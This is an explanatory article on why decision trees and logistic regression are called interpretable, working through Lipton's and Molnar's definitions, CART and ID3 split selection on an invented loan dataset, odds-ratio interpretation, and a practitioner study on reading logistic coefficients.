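# Why decision trees and logistic regression count as interpretable, and how tree size limits understanding of the whole model

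## What it means to understand a predictive model

Decision trees and logistic regression are long-established methods for predicting an outcome from recorded facts. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and the answers for a case lead to an end point that holds the prediction. Logistic regression multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists both as interpretable by design. Molnar contrasts them with neural networks, where a single prediction can take millions of multiplications and nobody can follow how the input leads to the output.

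FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason, according to company documentation described in Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). But "interpretable" covers several properties, and a model can have one and lack another. For example, a doctor may be able to follow a large decision tree for one patient in under a minute and still be unable to understand the whole tree.

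### From past cases to a model

A classifier is a model that takes a description of a case and returns a class ("will default", "will repay") or a probability for each class. Each input the model uses, such as whether a borrower has missed a payment, is called a feature. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes the usual way to build such a model, supervised learning, in which a learning algorithm takes many past cases with known outcomes and produces a model that predicts outcomes for new cases. Acting on a prediction requires a separate decision rule, such as discarding a message when the model's confidence that it is spam passes some threshold. Two lenders could use the same model of default and still turn away different people, because one refuses everybody above a 30% risk and the other everybody above 50%.

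In an invented example, a lender has records of 100 past loans. Each record shows how the loan ended and two yes/no features: whether the borrower had missed a payment before and whether they had high debt.

| Missed a payment | High debt | Loans | Defaults | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| No | Yes | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Yes | No | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 24 | 80% |
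| All loans | | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The numbers are small enough to check by hand, and no real borrower stands behind any of them.

This table is data; there is no model in it yet. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the learning algorithm as a function that takes a dataset to a model. With *D* for the table of loans, *I* for the learning algorithm and *m* for the trained model,

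*m* = *I*(*D*), and the prediction for a borrower with features *x* is *m*(*x*).

A person can understand either *I* or *m* without understanding the other. A statistician can know exactly how *I* works without having looked at the *m* it produced from these loans, and a loan officer can apply *m* all day without knowing where its numbers came from.

### Lipton's three notions of transparency

Lipton wrote his paper because he kept finding models described as interpretable without any explanation of what that meant. He first sets aside post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a prediction produced after training that may not describe the model's mechanism at all. He calls what remains transparency, meaning some understanding of how the model works, and looks for it in the whole model, in its parts and in the algorithm that trained it.

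*Simulatability* means, in the strictest sense, that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Lipton also describes it as a person being able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time, given the input and the model's parameters. His example is the common claim that a sparse linear model, which gives most features a weight of zero, is easier to interpret than a dense one on the same inputs, because there are fewer products to add up.

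*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can state. A node in a medical decision tree might correspond to the description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model built on the lender's two columns would not be decomposable if they were labeled only V1 and V2. Anyone could still work through it, since it has only two yes/no inputs, but nobody could say what its parts meant.

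*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure, *I* in the notation above. Lipton's example is the linear model. We understand the shape of its error surface (how the error varies with the model's weights) and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Training methods for deep neural networks work well in practice but have no such guarantee in advance. A linear model with 10,000 features is still fully transparent in this sense, though no person could contemplate the whole model at once.

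Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks that, because human cognition is limited, the range might span only several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range. A calculation of a thousand steps is only two orders of magnitude longer than one of ten, and few people would call both easy to follow. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 contributions, adopt Lipton's notions as their three categories of transparent model. They add that whether an explanation is clear depends on its audience, so an actuary and a loan applicant may disagree about what counts as reasonable time.

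Lipton also notes that simulatability can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for a single prediction. This distinction matters most for decision trees, because the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from the top to a leaf. A person may therefore be able to follow each prediction of a large tree without being able to grasp the whole tree. Lipton advises that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition. He follows this advice himself when he denies that trees and linear models are inherently interpretable, on the grounds that either can grow too large.

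### One case and the whole model

In *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of his textbook, Molnar distinguishes holistic from modular understanding by how much of the model a person is trying to understand. Global, holistic understanding means understanding how the model behaves over all possible inputs. Modular understanding means understanding its parts, such as the weights of a linear model or the splits and leaf predictions of a tree. Each split is a question about one feature, with a cut-off, and the leaves are the tree's end points.

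Molnar takes his holistic level from Lipton's strict sense of simulatability, and his modular level is close to decomposability, but the two schemes differ in how they treat the ability to calculate. Someone who can calculate *m*(*x*) for any applicant passes Lipton's pencil-and-paper test, but may still be unable to say whether a missed payment ever lowers a borrower's predicted risk, because answering that takes more than running the model.

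This hardly matters for the 100 loans, because two yes/no features allow only four kinds of borrower. Any model of these loans makes one prediction for each kind, so a reader could memorize even a neural network's behaviour. Twenty yes/no features allow 1,048,576 combinations, which is too many to memorize, so understanding the whole model requires some regularity in its structure that covers many combinations at once.

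Molnar doubts that people often understand a whole model. He argues that any model with more than a handful of parameters probably exceeds an average person's short-term memory, and that nobody can picture the surface that a linear model with five features defines in five-dimensional space. The argument about memory is stronger, because failing to picture something is weak evidence of failing to understand it. A person who knows that a linear score rises by the same amount for every missed payment, whatever the other features are, knows something about all inputs without picturing the surface. Molnar remains strict in the current edition (*Methods Overview*), where he would use the term "entirely interpretable" only for very sparse regressions and very short trees, "if at all". He also treats understanding an individual prediction as a separate level of interpretability. Trees do well at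 this level because the list of decisions that led to a prediction explains it.

Which level of understanding matters depends on who is asking. *Goals of Interpretability*, another of Molnar's chapters, gives the example of a person whose loan application is rejected by a machine learning system. To contest the rejection, the applicant needs some justification for that one prediction, but doesn't need to know how the model treats other people. A regulator deciding whether to approve a medical device needs the manufacturer to show that the model inside works as intended, including for future patients. For a loan model, "Why did this applicant get a predicted risk of 80%?" is a question about one case, while "Can a missed payment ever lower the predicted risk?" is about the whole model. One example is enough to answer yes to the second question, but answering no requires either checking every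 combination of features or arguing from the model's structure.

An accurate explanation of one prediction may not hold for others. Molnar's *Scope of Interpretability* illustrates this with apartment prices. Across the whole market, price may not rise linearly with size, but for a particular apartment of 100 square metres, the predicted price may well change linearly as the size goes up or down by 10 square metres. An owner who hears only about that apartment could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a studio, even though the explanation is correct for the larger one.

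### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A person can read a model correctly and still be wrong about what it describes. The statistician Leo Breiman warned that "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism" (Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*). He was writing about regressions, which statisticians valued for giving a simple picture of how inputs relate to an outcome. He pointed out that two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, and that both models can pass the standard checks of fit while giving different pictures of nature. This can happen even when both models are easy to read.

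The best-known case comes from a project in the United States in the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets neural networks did much better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived). Another method in the comparison produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

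The rule matched the records because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Using the rule to decide who could safely stay at home would have been dangerous. The logistic regression contained the same pattern as a negative weight on asthma, which the team could easily set to zero or make positive. The project used readable models such as logistic regression instead of the neural networks, because nobody could tell what other patterns like this the networks contained.

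People usually, and fairly, tell this story in favour of readable models, but reading the model exposed the problem only because the readers already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from the same project, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but could only recommend further investigation. They could read the model as easily on chest pain as on asthma, but they lacked the outside knowledge to judge what they read.

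Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish model audit from scientific inference. In an audit, one examines the model sceptically against facts or norms one already holds; in inference, one trusts the model enough to learn about the phenomenon from it. They illustrate inference with a linear model that predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in the predicted mathematics grade (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). To take 0.77 as a fact about pupils, one has to assume that the parts of the model stand for parts of the phenomenon, that the relation is linear, and that the model predicts well. This model does not predict especially well, with a mean squared error of 16.0 against 8.9 for a neural network. But the network used all the recorded features and the linear model used only one, so the comparison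 is little help in judging the two methods. Even if every assumption held, 0.77 would describe an association and would not show that better Portuguese causes better mathematics.

Researchers often skip these conditions. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 studies that applied post hoc explanation tools to opaque models, mostly in business research. About 42.5% of the studies treated the relationship between features and the model's predictions as evidence of the relationship between features and the actual outcome. In simulations where the true relationships were known, explanations could get the direction or relative importance of features wrong even when the model predicted accurately. A readable model avoids errors introduced by a separate explanation tool because it doesn't need one. It is still subject to Breiman's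 problem that equally accurate models can have different contents, which Wang and colleagues count among the main causes of the errors they measured.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation would not show that a model reaches its outputs in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Predictions are checked against outcomes and explanations against the model, and neither check tests for that match. Their argument concerns opaque models, but it seems to apply to small decision trees too, since reading a small tree correctly amounts to having a perfectly faithful explanation of it. They allow that a model can suggest hypotheses, provided that theory or experiment outside the model supports them. They deny that models can establish causes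 or mechanisms on their own, which is compatible with the more hopeful view of Freiesleben and colleagues, who claim only that models can reveal associations.

Among the borrowers in the 100 loans who had no missed payment, 40% of those with high debt defaulted, compared with 10% of those without. The lender cannot tell from the table whether paying off debt would make a given borrower safer, because something else, perhaps a lost job, might have caused both the debt and the default. A similar problem arises in real credit scoring. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to FICO's models, by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. Someone who understands the model will know that the score goes up, even though the borrower owes as much as before.

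## How a decision tree reaches a prediction and why a person can read it

A decision tree sorts cases into groups and gives every case in a group the same prediction. For the 100 loans, a tree that uses both features looks like this:

- Has the borrower missed a payment before?
  - No. Does the borrower have high debt?
    - No: 10% predicted risk of default (4 of 40 past loans)
    - Yes: 40% (8 of 20)
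  - Yes. Does the borrower have high debt?
    - No: 40% (4 of 10)
    - Yes: 80% (24 of 30)

This tree has three splits, four leaves and a depth of two. An applicant who has missed a payment but does not have high debt takes the "yes" branch at the first split and the "no" branch at the second, and reaches a leaf with a prediction of 40%. The whole calculation is these two checks, and the third split is not used because it is on the other branch.

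A split on a numerical feature compares its value with a cut-off. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* shows this on a much-studied set of measurements of 150 irises from three species. Flowers with petals no longer than 2.45 cm go to a leaf labelled *Iris setosa*. For the others, a second split at a petal width of 1.75 cm separates *versicolor* from *virginica*. The two splits classify 96% of the flowers correctly.

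### What a leaf holds

The learning algorithm sets each leaf's prediction from the past cases that end up there. If the tree predicts a probability, the prediction is the share of those cases with the outcome. If it predicts a quantity, such as a price, the prediction is usually the average of their values. In the loan tree, one of the two leaves that predict 40% has 10 loans and the other has 20. One more default would have raised the first to 50% but the second only to 45%. A reader who sees only the percentages cannot tell which would change more.

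Many trees show only a class in each leaf, usually the most common one. The loan tree would then have three leaves labelled "will repay" and one labelled "will default". The designer can also choose the labels by how serious each kind of mistake is. The American Mathematical Society's article describes a study of 215 heart-attack patients in San Diego, whose researchers counted missing a patient at risk of dying within 30 days as 8/3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the lender used the same ratio, a leaf would be labelled "will default" whenever its default rate exceeded 3/11, or about 27%. Both 40% leaves would change to "will default", although the loans are the same. A reader needs the percentage to check the estimate behind a label.

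### How the learner chooses the splits

The algorithm CART takes its name from *Classification and Regression Trees*, a 1984 book by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. CART grows a tree from the top down. It tries every candidate split on all the past cases, keeps the one that best separates the classes, and then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. For a numerical feature, it only has to try cut-offs at values that occur in the data, since every cut-off between two neighbouring values divides the cases the same way. The 150 irises, with four measurements each, give at most 600 candidates for the first split. The lender's data give two, one for each yes/no feature.

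To rank the candidates, CART needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The usual one is Gini impurity. If a share *p*ₖ of the group belongs to class *k*, then

Gini impurity = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ².

The Gini impurity is 0 when every case in a group belongs to the same class. With two classes, it is highest, at 0.5, when the group is evenly split. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019), the guide to a free program that implements many of CART's ideas, describes the impurity as the chance of guessing wrong if you pick a case at random and guess its class at random, in the same proportions as the group. For all 100 loans, of which 40% defaulted, it is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48.

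The two candidate first splits would produce these groups:

| Candidate split | Answer | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | No | 60 | 12 | 20% | 0.320 |
| Missed a payment | Yes | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.420 |
| High debt | No | 50 | 8 | 16% | 0.269 |
| High debt | Yes | 50 | 32 | 64% | 0.461 |

CART averages the impurity of the two groups, weighting each by its share of the cases. Splitting on a missed payment gives 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.36, and splitting on high debt gives about 0.365, so CART splits on the missed payment first because that leaves slightly lower impurity. Within each branch, only debt is left to split on. That split lowers the impurity from 0.32 to 0.28 among borrowers with no missed payment, and from 0.42 to 0.36 among the others. The tree then stops growing because no features remain. With more features, it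 would keep growing until the groups became too small or no split lowered the impurity, and the learner would usually prune the result.

Choosing the split that leads to the fewest wrong predictions can overlook useful splits. For the 60 borrowers with no missed payment, the best single guess before the split on debt is that all of them will repay, which is wrong 12 times. After the split, repayment is still the best guess in both groups, and it is still wrong 4 + 8 = 12 times. The split does not reduce the number of errors, even though it separates borrowers with a 10% default rate from borrowers with a 40% rate. Therneau and Atkinson raise the same objection with an example in which 80% of cases belong to one class. They add that with so large a majority, the first few splits very often cannot reduce the error.

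*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes another learner, ID3, which follows the same procedure with a measure from information theory. ID3 measures how many more bits of information are needed, on average, to identify a case's class, and chooses the feature that reduces this number most. In Quinlan's example, 9 of 14 Saturday mornings suit an unspecified activity and 5 do not, so identifying the class takes 0.940 bits. Knowing the outlook (sunny, overcast or rain) reduces this by 0.246 bits, compared with 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so the outlook goes at the top of the tree. In the loan example, the reduction is 0.185 bits for a missed payment and 0.182 for high debt, which gives the same first split as before. Therneau and Atkinson report that with two classes the two measures nearly always produce the same split.

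CART and ID3 are both greedy, meaning that they choose the best next split without checking what later splits could do. This can fail badly if, for example, the four kinds of borrower are equally common and borrowers default exactly when they have one of the two problems but not both. Neither question alone would lower the impurity, so a greedy learner would have no basis for choosing either, although the two together would sort the borrowers perfectly. Quinlan considered generating every tree that fits the data and picking the simplest, but there are so many that this works only for small tasks. He says that ID3 generally finds simple trees but may overlook better ones. A person can follow every step of CART and ID3, but neither has the guarantee of a unique solution that Lipton cited for linear models.

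### What a person can read off the tree

A person can understand a single split on its own. Breiman, who gave trees "an A+" for interpretability, illustrated this with a large decision tree from a late-1970s project on delays in criminal trials, which he showed to an audience of Colorado judges. One split separated District N from the other districts because its cases took longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had read the split correctly without help, but the tree showed only that cases in District N took longer, and the judge supplied the reason. The story is weak evidence that the judges could understand the whole tree.

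Reading a whole path gives a rule. Therneau and Atkinson show a tree built from preliminary Stanford data on 168 cardiac-arrest patients, of whom paramedics revived 24 on the spot. The researchers had 14 features for each patient, and the final tree uses three of them. Its four paths are:

- If the first heart rhythm was ventricular fibrillation or tachycardia and the patient improved after defibrillation, paramedics revived 20 of 25.
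- If the rhythm was one of those two and the patient did not improve after defibrillation, they revived 2 of 10.
- If the rhythm was anything else and the patient improved after drugs, they revived 2 of 33.
- If the rhythm was anything else and the patient did not improve after drugs, they revived none of 100.

These rules contain everything in the tree. There is one rule for each leaf, and it joins the conditions on the path to that leaf with "and". A doctor who doubts the second rule can look up those ten patients without considering the other three rules. A rule may include conditions that its prediction doesn't need, but it always gives the same prediction as the tree.

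The rules also cannot contradict each other, because each case has only one answer at every split and so follows one path to one leaf. A reader who has found the matching rule can stop looking. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) contrast this with models made of free-standing rules, where several rules may apply to the same case and give different predictions. Such a model needs a voting scheme to settle the prediction, and the reader has to understand that scheme as well.

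This assumes that every answer is available. When a value is missing, Therneau and Atkinson's program can use a surrogate, which is a split on a different feature that divides the cases in nearly the same way. In their data on 146 men with prostate cancer, the first split is on tumour grade. A surrogate based on the Gleason grade, another way of grading the tumour, sends 126 of the 146 patients down the same branch as the first split does. The short printout of the tree does not list the surrogates, so someone who reads only that printout would not know how a patient with no recorded tumour grade reached a leaf.

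A feature that does not appear in a tree cannot affect its predictions. The cardiac-arrest tree does not use age or sex, so changing either one never changes a patient's prediction. A reader can confirm this for all possible patients by checking the tree's three splits. Age may still be related to survival, because a tree can omit an informative feature. The prostate tree, for example, omits the Gleason grade, which sorts patients much as tumour grade does. Once the learner has split on one of two similar features, the other adds little.

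A reader can also see which different answers would have changed the prediction. A borrower with a missed payment and high debt has a predicted risk of 80%. With only one of the two, the predicted risk would be 40%, and with neither it would be 10%. These comparisons describe the model, not real borrowers. A change at the last split on a path is easy to follow, but in some trees a change near the top can take more work because it may bring in new questions. For example, a cardiac-arrest patient in the second group above has an estimated 20% chance of revival. If the patient's rhythm had been different, the prediction would have depended on the response to drugs instead of the response to defibrillation, and the reader would need that additional information.

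### The tree as a formula

The lecture slides SLDS LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning* give a compact formula for a tree, which they credit to the CART book. For a tree with *L* leaves, in the notation of the previous section,

*m*(*x*) = *c*₁ · 1{*x* ∈ *R*₁} + *c*₂ · 1{*x* ∈ *R*₂} + … + *c*_L · 1{*x* ∈ *R*_L}.

Here *R*ⱼ is the region of leaf *j*, meaning the set of all cases that would end up there, and *c*ⱼ is the leaf's prediction. The term 1{*x* ∈ *R*ⱼ} equals 1 if the case *x* lies in that region and 0 if it does not. It equals 1 only when the case meets every condition on the path, so it is also the product of a 1 or 0 for each condition. Let *a* be 1 for a borrower who has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and let *b* do the same for high debt. The loan tree is then

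*m*(*x*) = 0.10(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + 0.40(1 − *a*)*b* + 0.40*a*(1 − *b*) + 0.80*ab*.

For the applicant with a missed payment and no high debt, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the third term gives 0.40 and the other three are zero. Only one term in the sum can be nonzero for each case, because each case lies in exactly one region. A person using the tree therefore doesn't have to add anything up.

The formula also shows that the order of the two questions in the drawing is not part of the prediction rule. If the lender had asked about debt first and missed payments second, the drawing would look different, but the tree would have the same four regions, the same four predictions and the same formula. The order therefore does not show that a missed payment matters more than high debt. Missed payments came first because of a difference of less than 0.005 in impurity, and a few different loans could have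 reversed the order.

### What the reader needs to know already

Reading a tree this way assumes that the tree is decomposable. For this, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues formally require every feature to express a concept that the user understands without further explanation. Columns such as age or salary usually qualify, but the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph does not.

A person reading the tree must also be able to understand the numbers at the splits. The same paper includes a small tree that diagnoses Covid-19 in invented patients, and one of its splits tests whether lung capacity is at most −1.02. Lung capacity cannot be negative, but the software had standardized the data, so −1.02 means about one standard deviation below the average patient. A doctor could not apply the split to a reading in litres without knowing the average and the standard deviation. Converting the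 cut-offs back to their original units would make the tree readable without changing any prediction.

A cut-off in familiar units can still be puzzling. The prostate tree splits several times on the percentage of tumour cells in a certain growth phase. In one group of patients with high-grade tumours, the disease progressed in 29% of those with less than 11.005% of cells in that phase, 71% of those between 11.005% and 11.845%, and 14% of those between 11.845% and 13.2%. Anyone can follow these splits, but it is hard to see why the risk should rise sharply and fall again within about two percentage points. The middle group has only seven patients, so chance is a plausible explanation, and pruning is partly meant to remove such splits.

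Some trees split on more than one feature at a time. CART, for example, can split on a weighted combination of several features. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues give the example of comparing 0.3 times age plus 0.7 times blood pressure with a cut-off. Such a split may make the tree smaller, but it no longer corresponds to a plain statement about the patient. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accordingly count a tree as simulatable only if it is fairly small and uses few features whose meaning is easy to understand. In their scheme, a tree too large for a person to work through in full is at best decomposable, and one that also combines features in complex ways is only algorithmically transparent.

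### Where the claim comes from

Much of the early work on decision trees aimed to produce knowledge people could use. Quinlan traces ID3 back to the Concept Learning System of the 1960s, which built trees by weighing the cost of measuring a feature against the cost of misclassifying a case. He developed ID3 in response to a challenge from the AI researcher Donald Michie. The program had to decide from the pattern of pieces whether certain rook-against-knight chess endgames were lost within a fixed number of moves.

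Interest grew with expert systems, programs that apply explicitly written knowledge, often in the form of rules. Engineers obtained the rules by interviewing specialists, which Quinlan says typically yielded a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called this the "bottleneck" problem. A tree learned from past cases could avoid this bottleneck if its paths could serve as rules. Michalski, another early machine-learning researcher, set a similar standard for learning programs in general. He is quoted by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues as saying that the results should resemble the descriptions a human expert might produce from the same observations.

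One of the first applications of CART, a decision-tree method developed by statisticians, was a simple test to identify heart-attack patients at high risk. Researchers in San Diego recorded 19 features for each patient, and CART reduced the problem to three questions about the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, age, and sinus tachycardia (a fast but regular heartbeat). According to an American Mathematical Society article, the test was more accurate than any other then known.

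Quinlan soon doubted whether trees in general met this standard. In *Induction of Decision Trees*, he preferred simple trees mainly because he expected them to predict new cases better. By the end of the same year, in *Simplifying Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) warned that learned trees were often too complex for experts to understand. He questioned whether such a tree should be called knowledge, however well it worked.

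The claim that trees are readable became standard anyway. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) list decision trees, rules and linear models as the few models the literature recognizes as interpretable. Some of the works they reviewed used a model's size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules, to estimate how hard it is to understand. None of them reported an experiment on how long people needed to understand an explanation.

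## How logistic regression reaches a probability and what a coefficient says

The coefficients of a logistic regression are the weights in its sum, which is on a scale called log-odds. They are easy to read on that scale, but people usually want to know the probability, and converting log-odds to a probability is hard to do in one's head.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In an example from UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?*, the probability is 0.8, so the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 1.39. An event with a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a less likely event has negative log-odds.

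For a case with features *x*₁ to *x*ₚ, the model is

log-odds = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ₚ

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

The numbers *β*₁ to *β*ₚ are the coefficients. The intercept, *β*₀, is the log-odds of a case whose features are all zero. The second line is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability.

The model uses log-odds because a weighted sum can be any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Molnar's chapter *Logistic Regression* shows the problems with fitting a straight line to outcomes coded as 0 and 1. In simulated data on tumour size, some of the line's predictions are above 1. Adding two tumours moves the line so far that a cut-off of 0.5 no longer separates the two types, but barely changes the logistic curve.

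### The model of the 100 loans

The four kinds of borrower have these odds of default:

| Missed a payment | High debt | Default rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| No | Yes | 40% | 2/3 | −0.41 |
| Yes | No | 40% | 2/3 | −0.41 |
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |

Going from no problems to one multiplies the odds by 6, from 1/9 to 2/3. Going from one problem to two multiplies them by 6 again, from 2/3 to 4. Multiplying the odds by 6 is the same as adding ln 6, about 1.79, to the log-odds, so the model is

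log-odds of default = −2.20 + 1.79*a* + 1.79*b*,

where −2.20 is ln(1/9), and *a* and *b* stand for a missed payment and high debt, as in the tree's formula. For a borrower with both problems the sum is 1.39 (before rounding), and the logistic function turns this into 80%.

The learning algorithm finds these numbers by minimizing the logistic loss, summed over all the past loans. The loss for each loan is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Within a group of identical borrowers, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the group's default rate. This model matches all four default rates, so no other coefficients could give a lower loss on these loans.

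The match is perfect because of how the example was invented. A model with three numbers to set usually can't reproduce four default rates exactly. Suppose 27 of the 30 borrowers with both problems had defaulted instead of 24. The rates would then be 10%, 40%, 40% and 90%, but the best-fitting logistic regression would predict about 8%, 43%, 46% and 88%. To match the rates exactly, the model would need an extra term for having both problems, called an interaction. Molnar lists the need to add interactions by hand among the weaknesses of logistic regression.

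The guarantee of a unique solution that Lipton cited for linear models also has an exception in logistic regression. If every borrower with a missed payment had defaulted and nobody else had, a larger coefficient would always fit the data better, and training would never settle on a value. Molnar calls this unfortunate because such a feature is very useful. The usual remedy is to penalize large coefficients.

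### What a reader can learn from a coefficient

Raising a feature by one unit adds its coefficient *β* to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^*β*, called the odds ratio. In Molnar's example, a coefficient of 0.7 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2, so a one-unit increase raises odds of 2 to about 4. The odds ratio is above 1 for a positive coefficient and below 1 for a negative one, and a coefficient of zero leaves the odds unchanged.

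A logistic regression has one coefficient for each feature, however many combinations of features there are. A reader can therefore tell from the sign of one coefficient whether a missed payment can ever lower the predicted risk. If the coefficient is positive, each missed payment raises the log-odds by the same amount for every borrower, and higher log-odds always mean a higher probability. This holds as long as missed payments appear in only one term of the sum. If the model also has an interaction between missed payments and debt, the reader has to check both terms.

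Because the contributions add up, a reader can also split one prediction into parts. The borrower with both problems starts at −2.20, and the missed payment and the debt each add 1.79. A reader who thinks the debt record is wrong can subtract its 1.79 without changing the other parts.

The size of a coefficient is harder to interpret than its sign because it depends on the feature's units. Molnar fits a model that predicts whether a Chinstrap penguin is female. The coefficient for flipper length in millimetres is −0.16, so each extra millimetre multiplies the odds of being female by 0.85. If flipper length were measured in centimetres, the coefficient would be −1.6 and the odds ratio 0.20, but the predictions would be the same. A reader therefore can't rank features by their coefficients without considering what one unit of each feature means.

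Two other numbers in the penguin model are easy to misread. The intercept of 95.86 implies odds of about 4 × 10⁴¹ that a penguin is female, but these are the odds for a light penguin with a flipper and bill of zero length, and no such penguin exists. The odds ratio of 1.92 for penguins of regular weight compared with light ones looks large but is very uncertain. Its coefficient is 0.65 with a standard error of 1.25, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one in the opposite direction.

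An odds ratio also applies only when the other features in the model stay fixed, and its value can change when the modeller adds or removes one of them.

### Why the effect on the probability varies

In the loan model, a missed payment raises the predicted risk by 30 percentage points for a borrower without high debt, from 10% to 40%. For a borrower with high debt, it raises the risk by 40 percentage points, from 40% to 80%. The coefficient is 1.79 in both cases. The effect varies even more across a wider range of starting risks:

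| Risk before | Odds before | Odds after multiplying by 6 | Risk after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.061 | 5.7% | 4.7 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.667 | 40% | 30 |
| 40% | 0.667 | 4 | 80% | 40 |
| 80% | 4 | 24 | 96% | 16 |
| 95% | 19 | 114 | 99.1% | 4.1 |

An odds ratio of 6 can raise a probability by at most 42 percentage points, from 29% to 71%. When the probability is near 0% or 100%, the same coefficient changes it very little.

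An odds ratio of 6 multiplies the odds by six, which is easily misread as "six times the risk". The misreading is nearly right for a 1% risk, which rises to 5.7%, but six times a 40% risk would be 240%, which is impossible. Even Molnar's chapter at one point describes the probability as changing by a factor, although its derivation correctly applies the factor to the odds. To interpret the model in terms of probabilities, Molnar recommends an additional tool such as a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes with a feature. Such a plot is useful because the coefficients alone don't give most readers what they want to know.

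### A test with practitioners

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can use coefficients to predict what a model will do in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* In their invented opening example, Alice has a predicted risk of 10%, Bob has one of 25%, and anyone at 50% or above counts as high-risk. Both want to know what happens if a certain feature rises by one unit, and both learn that its coefficient is 1.61, or about ln 5.

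Alice has to convert her 10% into odds of 0.111, multiply by 5 to get 0.556, and convert back to get 35.7%. The same steps take Bob from 25% to 62.5%. Alice is still low-risk but Bob is now high-risk, although both received the same explanation. Neither could tell this from the coefficient without doing the calculation.

For the experiment, the researchers sent an online questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their firm, JP Morgan. Participation was voluntary and anonymous. Forty-six people responded, and the analysis covers the 36 who completed the training examples and answered more than 35% of the test questions.

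Each question showed the coefficients of two small models, an input with two features, and each model's output for that input. One model was a logistic regression and the other was a linearised version of it, but participants did not know this. Participants then predicted whether each model's output would go up or down if one feature changed (the direction task) and by how much (the magnitude task). For the magnitude, they could choose about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or answer "don't know". They saw three training examples, which showed how the outputs moved as one feature changed by increasing amounts, and then answered six test questions.

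Participants did slightly better on direction with the linearised model, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 16 percentage points for the difference in success rates. A small gap is expected because the sign of the coefficient gives the answer for both models. Participants did much better on magnitude with the linearised model, with an interval of 23 to 50 percentage points. The most common response for the logistic model was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and few were correct. Most answers for the linearised model were correct.

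In the questionnaire, only one person chose the logistic regression as easier to use, while 13 chose the linearised model. A slightly larger group chose neither. People who got the linearised model right were often not confident that they understood it.

Dervovic and colleagues attribute the gap on magnitude to the difficulty of reasoning in log-odds. Another possible explanation is that participants did not know one of the models was a logistic regression. An expert who knows the formula can work out Alice's new risk with a calculator, but someone who sees only three coefficients has to guess the formula from a few examples, and a straight line is much easier to guess. The result is therefore good evidence that publishing coefficients without explanation communicates little about probabilities, but weaker evidence about people who know what kind of model they are reading. The participants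 were also all volunteers from one firm, where the linearised model's designers worked. The participants' professional skill makes their poor results on logistic regression more striking, but borrowers or doctors might respond differently to either model.

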